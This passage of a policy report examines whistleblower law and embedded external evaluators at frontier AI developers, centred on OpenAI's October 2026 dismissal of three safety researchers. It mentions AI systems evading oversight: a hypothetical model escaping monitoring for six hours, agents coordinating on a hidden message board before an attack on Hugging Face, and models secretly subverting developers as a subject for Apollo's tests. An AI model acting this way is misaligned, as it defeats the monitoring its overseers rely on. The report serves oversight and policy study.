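| Remedy | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Court orders against retaliation, and legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages | Varies by country, but must include interim relief and compensation |

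The definition of an employee has decided many whistleblower cases. Sarbanes-Oxley, a federal law of 2002, protects people who report shareholder fraud at listed companies, which now include Anthropic. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI and a partner organisation, notes that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law were dismissed, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later had to amend the law.

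SB 53 could lead to a similar dispute, because the engineer who first notices strange activity may not be officially responsible for safety. The federal bill avoids this by covering all employees and contractors. But it would probably leave out researchers at outside evaluation organisations, who don't work for the developer and often don't work for one of its paid contractors either. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect anyone a developer has given access under a written agreement.

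They also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. They know of no other federal whistleblower law with such a test. The bill also covers only breaches of federal law, although most new AI rules come from the states. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to show that it also involved a danger or a security weakness.

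None of the American texts protects an employee who goes straight to the public. The EU directive protects an employee who goes public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. "A Right to Warn" asked for something close to this. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the federal bill, with an exception for classified information.

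The remedies matter most to people with a lot to lose. Under the federal bill, an employee would have to show only that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The bill provides for double back pay, but the courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, so an employee could win her case and still be much poorer than if she had kept quiet. Many researchers also hold visas that depend on their employer, and the bill does not mention immigration status.

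Gitau and colleagues suggest counting equity explicitly, letting a threatened employee stay in the country while her complaint is pending, and fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. They would also copy a California rule that presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. Fines that large would probably lose the bill some of the goodwill it has because its demands are modest.

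### An engineer whose company broke no law

Suppose an engineer maintains the computers that run a developer's AI models. She finds that a model in internal use evaded monitoring for six hours. The model harmed nobody and touched no outside system, the company kept all its published safety promises, and no law required it to report the event. Her managers restore the monitoring, write a short note and keep using the model. She thinks it will happen again, so she writes to California's attorney general, and the company fires her.

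She would probably lose under California's general statute. She needs reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a law, and she knows of no law that anyone broke. SB 53 has made this statute somewhat more useful by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An engineer who reasonably believed that her company had violated its framework would be reporting a suspected breach of law, even if she turned out to be wrong.

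SB 53's own protection might not cover her. The company would argue that she maintains computers and has no responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. If she belonged to the monitoring team, the company would instead dispute the size of the danger. Under SB 53, a model's evasion of its developer's control can be a catastrophic risk, but she would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was substantial and could contribute to harm on the very large scale the law requires. Six uneventful hours are weak evidence of that, although her case would be stronger if the model was also very good at hacking.

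The federal bill would suit her better if it became law. Her job title would not matter, and she could report a danger even if it broke no law. But the company would answer that it had restored the monitoring and written a note, and a court would have to decide whether this was an "appropriate" response. She would also have done better to write to a member of Congress than to a state attorney general, because the bill does not list state attorneys general among the recipients.

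The EU rules would do little for her in California, because a European country's employment law would have to apply to her American job. She would have a real chance of protection if she worked in a Dublin office. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and she could tell the AI Office that her company's response defeated the purpose of that duty. She would be protected even if she was mistaken, as long as she had reasonable grounds for what she reported.

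### The federal bill in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate on 15 May 2025 as S.1792. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House version, H.R.3460. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley's office later publicised a letter in which 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. More than a year after the referral, *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker Legisletter, still listed no further action.

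In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. The attempt seems to have failed, since Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Neither chamber appears to have passed it by early December. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to introduce it again.

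They may find the next Congress more receptive. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and the bill has always had sponsors from both parties. But the bill will have to compete for attention with more ambitious proposals, including one for compulsory incident reports and audits.

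### What the companies promise

An employee will usually start with her own company's procedure for reporting concerns. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Transformer. Transformer later reported that Anthropic was about to become the second. OpenAI's staff can report in several ways, including through an anonymous hotline, and the company promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns in good faith. It also confirms that staff may report to government agencies regardless of their confidentiality agreements.

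Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, staff could already anonymously report suspected violations of the policy. Anthropic also promised in the policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, which was the main demand of "A Right to Warn".

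A company can change a policy like this whenever it chooses, but since January SB 53 has set minimum requirements for the largest developers. They must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and show the reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. The engineer who maintains the computers may have no right to any of this, for the same reason that SB 53 may not protect her from dismissal. Whether her warning reached the board would then depend on the company's own policy.

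## Why employees' reports can fail

An employee's warning prevents harm only if six steps succeed. The employee has to see the evidence, recognise the danger, decide to speak and find a channel to someone with the power to act. That person then has to believe the warning and act on it. With this many steps, the process can fail often even if each step usually succeeds. Nobody has measured the real rates, but if each step succeeded 80% of the time, only about a quarter of dangers would lead to action (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

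Two OpenAI employees apparently noticed a real weakness and told the right people before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company did not fix it in time. Constantin reports that the twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October said the two had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, and there is no sign that the two employees knew about the agents' message board.

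### Where a warning gets lost

Companies divide their secrets between teams so that any one leak does less damage. As a result, an engineer may see a strange alert without knowing what task the agent had, and the researcher who set the task may never see the alert. Sometimes nobody sees the evidence at first, as with Anthropic's three intrusions, where it was in the company's logs but nobody read it until the company looked for it.

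People who do see the evidence may not think it dangerous. Many tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the staff who run them often read odd transcripts and probably get used to them. The OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May had the facts, as did the responders who let the evaluation continue in June.

An employee who recognises a danger has a lot to lose by speaking. She has signed an agreement not to disclose confidential information, and she may not know which exceptions the law makes. If she leaves the company, she also forfeits her unvested shares, which could easily be worth several hundred thousand dollars for an engineer at Anthropic. If she is in the United States on an H-1B visa, a common visa for skilled foreign workers, she generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country.

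Loyalty can also discourage employees from reporting. Some safety researchers join a company because they think it more responsible than its rivals, and they may worry that a scandal would only help a less careful competitor. After OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October, they wrote a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they still called themselves "immensely proud" to have been part of its team.

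If an employee decides to speak, the available channel may lead back to the people she is complaining about, or there may be no confidential channel. An investigation into Altman's conduct ended with his return to OpenAI's board in March 2024. Staff had no confidential way to share information with the investigators, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

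The employee also has to be convincing. Without documents, she can offer only her word against the company's, but copying the transcript gives the company a reason to fire her and perhaps to sue. Axios's sources in November offered no such proof, so outsiders could do little with their claims.

Finally, an executive can believe a warning and decide that the risk is worth taking. In the House Democrats' account, the executives had a schedule to keep and do not seem to have told the two employees that they were wrong.

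### Fifty witnesses or five

Suppose that n employees see the evidence, and that each independently reports it with probability p. Each stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each witness has a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 64% with fifty witnesses and about 10% with five. For five witnesses to match the 64%, each would need about an 18% chance of reporting, nine times as high.

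The 2% is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking staff at frontier developers whether they have seen a danger, reported it or suffered for reporting it. The closest available figure comes from a July 2026 petition that asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Its 1,386 signatories included Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later fired. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces a post in which she guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. But signing a policy petition with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting an incident alone, so the share of employees willing to report is probably lower.

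The formula also holds only if the witnesses decide independently, and in a company they don't. They work for the same managers, hold the same shares and hear the same stories about who got fired. Suppose the mood in the company is open one time in ten, and each witness then reports with probability 20%, while the rest of the time everyone is frightened and nobody reports. The average probability is still 2%, but fifty witnesses now give only a 10% chance of a report, about the same as five independent ones. Another fifty would add almost nothing, because in a frightened company they would keep quiet too.

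A visible dismissal can do great damage because it makes every witness less likely to report. Witnesses may also assume that a colleague has already reported the problem, in which case each becomes less likely to report as the number of witnesses grows. Courage can spread too, although someone has to go first. The 13 people who signed "A Right to Warn" presumably found it easier to speak up together.

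The number of human witnesses is probably falling too, because a developer whose agents write code, run experiments and read logs needs fewer people for those jobs. In OpenAI's new monitoring system, software already reviews suspicious activity first. The system should catch more incidents than tired engineers would, but fewer people may see each one. If the software wrongly dismisses an alert, there may be no human witness, in which case n = 0 and the formula gives zero no matter how brave the staff are.

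### Evidence from corporate fraud

Other industries have better data on whether employees speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who brought to light 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17%, journalists and industry regulators for about 13% each, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Employees were an important source, but most of the cases came to light in other ways.

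Employees often say that speaking up harmed their careers. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Employees who stay anonymous may fare better, but colleagues who are thinking of speaking up will mostly hear about the named cases, which may discourage them.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. They attribute the gap largely to financial rewards. American law lets a person who knows of fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, and health care companies get much of their income from government programmes. The industries differ in other ways too, but it is hard to think of another difference that would explain such a large gap.

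A study of this kind can include only frauds that somebody discovered. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists tried to estimate how many go undetected. They used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors, who examined the books afresh. They concluded that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

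Surveys give a less clear picture of retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, regularly asks employees whether they have reported misconduct and what happened next. In its 2020 survey, 79% of the Americans who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017 and 21% in 2013. Retaliation is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years, so part of the rise probably comes from changes in how the survey asked the question and whom it reached. The survey also counts milder treatment as retaliation, such as being ignored by colleagues. Retaliation therefore seems to be common, but these surveys don't give a reliable estimate of its rate.

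These findings carry over to AI only roughly. Fraud is illegal and leaves traces in the accounts, so an employee who finds it knows that something is wrong, while an engineer looking at a strange transcript often can't tell. Many employees of AI companies also took the job because they worry about AI, a motive that has little parallel in accounting. This might make them more willing to report than the fraud data suggest, though the dismissals at OpenAI may have made them less so.

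### The exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to keep former employees quiet. According to *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost*, an article in the Croatian business weekly Lider, the exit agreement banned them from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose equity they had already earned.

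Several prominent safety researchers left OpenAI that spring, and most said little. Because of the secrecy, the public couldn't tell whether they had no complaints or had signed agreements not to voice them. Daniel Kokotajlo revealed the problem by refusing to sign such an agreement.

Altman then acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a clause about potentially cancelling equity, and said the company was already changing it. In a statement that Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reports in Hungarian, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from the ban unless the obligation was mutual. It also apologised for not changing the wording sooner.

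The clause could deter employees from speaking out without ever being used, because an employee with millions of dollars at stake would have been rash to test whether OpenAI would enforce it. OpenAI claims it never used the clause, which may well be true.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar, the congressman who later led the House Democrats' letter, responded that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

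All three had been trying to keep the reasoning of AI models visible to people. Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors can read these steps for signs of bad intentions. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on the value of this monitoring, which Wang co-authored. By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs in which models would do more of their thinking without writing it down.

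Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one in August. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about it and removed company secrets before sharing it.

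Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. People inside OpenAI already disagreed about the investigation. Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for safety research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

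On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company began looking for the leaker. Security staff called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

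The table lists the reasons the researchers say the company gave them, along with the researchers' answers and OpenAI's comments. It draws on the Hindustan Times, the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
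|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same comment about Signal |
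| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported this at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. In the letter they made public on 8 October, they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

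OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* has the full statement, in which the company also agreed that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring was important. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

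Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired the three at the end of a leak investigation, that Korbak was METR's contact, or that researchers used Signal. The three say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI has not publicly said what information they allegedly mishandled or who received it, so outsiders cannot check the most important claim.

The known facts fit either side's story. OpenAI removed three of its most outspoken safety staff on the same day, and the reasons it gave Korbak and Balesni sound like a description of their jobs, which looks bad for the company. But OpenAI had grounds to look for a leaker, and its model designs are secrets that any competitor would want. Anthropic is similarly cautious and doesn't let its own staff share model designs with METR. An employer may also have good legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, as thezvi concedes, although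 he thinks most outsiders who have discussed the case believe the researchers.

OpenAI may also have learned to say less about why it fires people. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers from its safety teams, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear at the time what the information was. Aschenbrenner, who had taken security concerns to the board, later said that OpenAI had told him exactly which action he was fired for. In thezvi's view, giving him the reason made OpenAI look worse than silence would have.

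The three are not obviously whistleblowers. They warned people inside the company who could act, which is enough under the definition used here, but nobody has shown that they told outsiders about a hidden incident, and they deny leaking anything. OpenAI punished them for dissent or for cooperating with evaluators if their account is right, or for a breach of confidence if OpenAI's is, though they were also critics of the company.

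Their former colleagues may be more afraid either way, because they can't tell what the three did wrong. Korbak says that people still at OpenAI have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but such fear would be natural. Axios still found plenty of sources for its November article, so not everyone stopped talking. Some employees may have concluded that talking anonymously to a reporter is safer than talking openly to an evaluator, even though the law protects them less when they do.

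The House Democrats' letter, dated 29 October, contained 11 sets of questions for OpenAI. The lawmakers wanted to know what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They asked for answers by 13 November, but none appears to have become public.

The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as evaluators. The researchers had asked for clear rules on how employees may talk to such organisations. The first rules to become public are restrictive, and will probably not reassure an employee with a complaint about her managers. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts evaluators from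 Apollo Research, another of the four, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

### What the proposed remedies leave unsolved

The simplest remedy is an anonymous channel. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded to "A Right to Warn" by pointing to the "integrity hotline" it already had. A hotline helps an employee who fears her manager but trusts the people who read the messages.

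Anonymity works badly in a small group, though. A company will struggle to work out who reported a transcript if fifty people could have seen it, but may identify the person quickly if only five could. Having few witnesses is therefore a problem both because fewer people can speak and because each is easier to identify. Investigators also find it hard to question an anonymous reporter further unless the reporting channel lets them exchange messages.

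Companies could let more staff read logs and incident reports. Anonymity would then protect a whistleblower better, because more people could have been the source. It would also make leaks more likely, and after September 2026 OpenAI is unlikely to want more people reading about its newest designs. A reasonable compromise might be to share widely what an agent did but keep the model's design secret, since a colleague can usually recognise a break-in without knowing how the model works.

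Rewards address the loss of income, and the fraud data suggest that they work. The SEC's programme pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million. But an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law will usually bring in no penalty, so a reward fund for AI would need another source of money. It would also need a way to put a monetary value on a disaster that did not happen. Rewards that rise with the penalty can also tempt insiders to let the harm grow before they report it.

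Limits on confidentiality agreements give employees one less reason to stay silent. OpenAI's change of policy in 2024 freed former employees to criticise it, and Korbak could say publicly, while still employed there, that he was unhappy with much of what the company did. But companies need to protect real secrets, so any reform will leave some confidentiality rules in place. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three critics under its rules on handling information, without needing a ban on criticism. Whether or not it applied those rules honestly, another company could use similar ones as a pretext for dismissing critics.

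Laws against retaliation protect only certain employees. Winshell (2025) points out in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the state's new AI law narrowed that group. A protected employee also has to show that her dismissal was connected to her report. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and even a court might find it hard, because an employer can nearly always find some rule that a busy employee has broken.

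Employees' reports would be more likely to succeed if they had better proof. A regulator could let employees describe where a record is without taking a copy, and then demand it from the company. This would protect the company's secrets and spare the employee an accusation of theft. It would fail if the company had deleted the record, or if the employee's description was so precise that it identified her. Deleted messages can also hurt the employee. If Korbak's chats with Greenblatt are gone, Korbak may have lost his best evidence that they contained nothing improper.

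None of these remedies ensures that a warning is accurate. An engineer can mistake a simulated target for a real one, or not know that another team has already dealt with the problem. Someone who expects to be fired for poor work can file a safety report to make the dismissal look like retaliation, and a reward gives people a reason to exaggerate. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits in health care. But the whistleblowers they studied could point to invoices, and a claim about what an AI model might do is much harder to test.

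An employee with a bad motive can still make a true report, so it seems better to check the claim than the employee's character. The harm from a mistaken report depends on where the employee takes it. A false alarm inside the company may waste a few days, while one in a newspaper can damage a company that did nothing wrong and make readers less willing to believe the next warning. This is a good argument for sending reports to a regulator first, but the regulator would have to read the company's logs to know whether the employee was right.

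## The case for evaluators admitted by agreement

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company for a period, with access to its internal systems. She can check an employee's warning against the company's logs and look for problems that no employee has noticed. Some AI executives want companies to invite evaluators in now, on negotiated terms, without waiting for a law. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do so in September 2026 and have since signed agreements.

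### Why invite them

The main attraction of admitting evaluators by agreement is that it can be faster than legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that companies should act in parallel with legislators because laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly. Anthropic took 33 days from promising evaluators access to announcing that they had it, and OpenAI took 65 days from making a similar promise to announcing its agreements. The federal whistleblower bill has been pending since May 2025, even though it would require little of companies.

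The two sides can also change an agreement as they learn what works. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its monitoring system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from it. In September, METR (2026) let Anthropic review and edit its summary of tests on the model Claude Opus 5.5. For a larger assessment published in November, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. A law drafted in July might have fixed the pilot's terms in place, although a company can also use the flexibility of an agreement to make the terms worse.

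Companies also worry about their secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material and publish their conclusions. Companies can also take precautions. In the summer pilot, OpenAI had someone accompany both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on devices that never left the building.

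Finally, an evaluator who cannot fine a company may get franker answers than a prosecutor. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. It sued the company on the day OpenAI announced it was letting in four groups of evaluators.

### From an essay to the White House

Companies were inviting outsiders to test their models well before 2026. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. For a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Each of these projects covered a set subject and then ended.

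On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would verify that the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did, and Amodei called on governments to require other developers to do the same.

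Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. An embedded evaluator could decide for herself that something the company had left out was important.

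Amodei also compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. The comparison is awkward for anyone who favours purely voluntary access, because bank supervisors have legal authority and a bank cannot make them leave.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman immediately welcomed this proposal and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access like an employee's.

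On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
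- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people

Amodei's proposal had spread from one company to six in 17 days, but it had become much weaker. None of the four commitments requires a company to grant employee-like access or publish anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the commitments are voluntary and that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The signatories wrote, however, that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

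### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. The company sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may dispute them in public. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

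SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. For now, Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable review, so the public can conclude little if no review appears. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

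OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has a different task, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi set out from the company's post:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
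- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. A second assessment, of the monitoring itself, still depends on agreement about its scope.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to measure alignment after training.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

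The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for the four organisations at OpenAI. It also draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and two UA.News articles, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
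|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Systems open to them | Roughly those that Anthropic's risk assessment teams use | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant code, training data and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Internal models and training runs |
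| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | One training run in the first phase | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access | Unclear |
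| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Some findings as the work proceeds |

The programmes differ sharply in how evaluators may talk to staff. At OpenAI, Apollo is also restricted in how it may use what staff tell it. If an engineer mentions that somebody switched off the monitoring for a weekend, Apollo cannot publish this on her word alone. It must either confirm the claim independently, for example from the logs, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the claim is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

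This rule has a reasonable justification, since engineers can be wrong and a garbled remark could unfairly damage the company. But a request for attestation also reveals to OpenAI what one of its employees has been talking about, and it might identify her if only a few approved employees could have known the fact.

No evaluator at OpenAI has access to Slack, where the company's staff message each other. Sydney Von Arx, the Nightingale founder who helped find the agents' edits to the German-language website, considers this a glaring omission. Internal messages are an obvious place to look for problems that someone noticed but never formally reported.

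The restriction on Transluce's report may matter even more. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish results about such models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees the company's safety decisions, will receive the complete findings, so somebody with authority should at least read them.

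### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Many AI safety researchers think that OpenAI has given much less access than Altman promised. Transluce, which has strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, has a grievance against the company. Boise State Public Radio quotes him calling Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

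thezvi adds that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, also finds METR's assignment extremely narrow, though he considers the collaborations reasonable as a first step towards something broader.

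OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". A spokesperson added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can get formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

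The lack of standards explains why the two companies' terms differ, but not why OpenAI's are narrower, since Anthropic faced the same lack of standards a month earlier. OpenAI presented its agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. They may well satisfy the Accord, which requires very little, but they fall well short of what Altman promised on 12 September.

Still, METR's assignment seems sensible. The events that led to the attack on Hugging Face began with agents in a training run, and METR will examine the largest run OpenAI has done, choosing its own priorities within it. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information on how test results influence release decisions. If the terms of that assessment are no better than the current ones, it will be much harder to believe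 that OpenAI means to deepen access.

### Six people at Anthropic

Anthropic's programme has a different weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He would rather have them than not, but he notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects METR's people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. But John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

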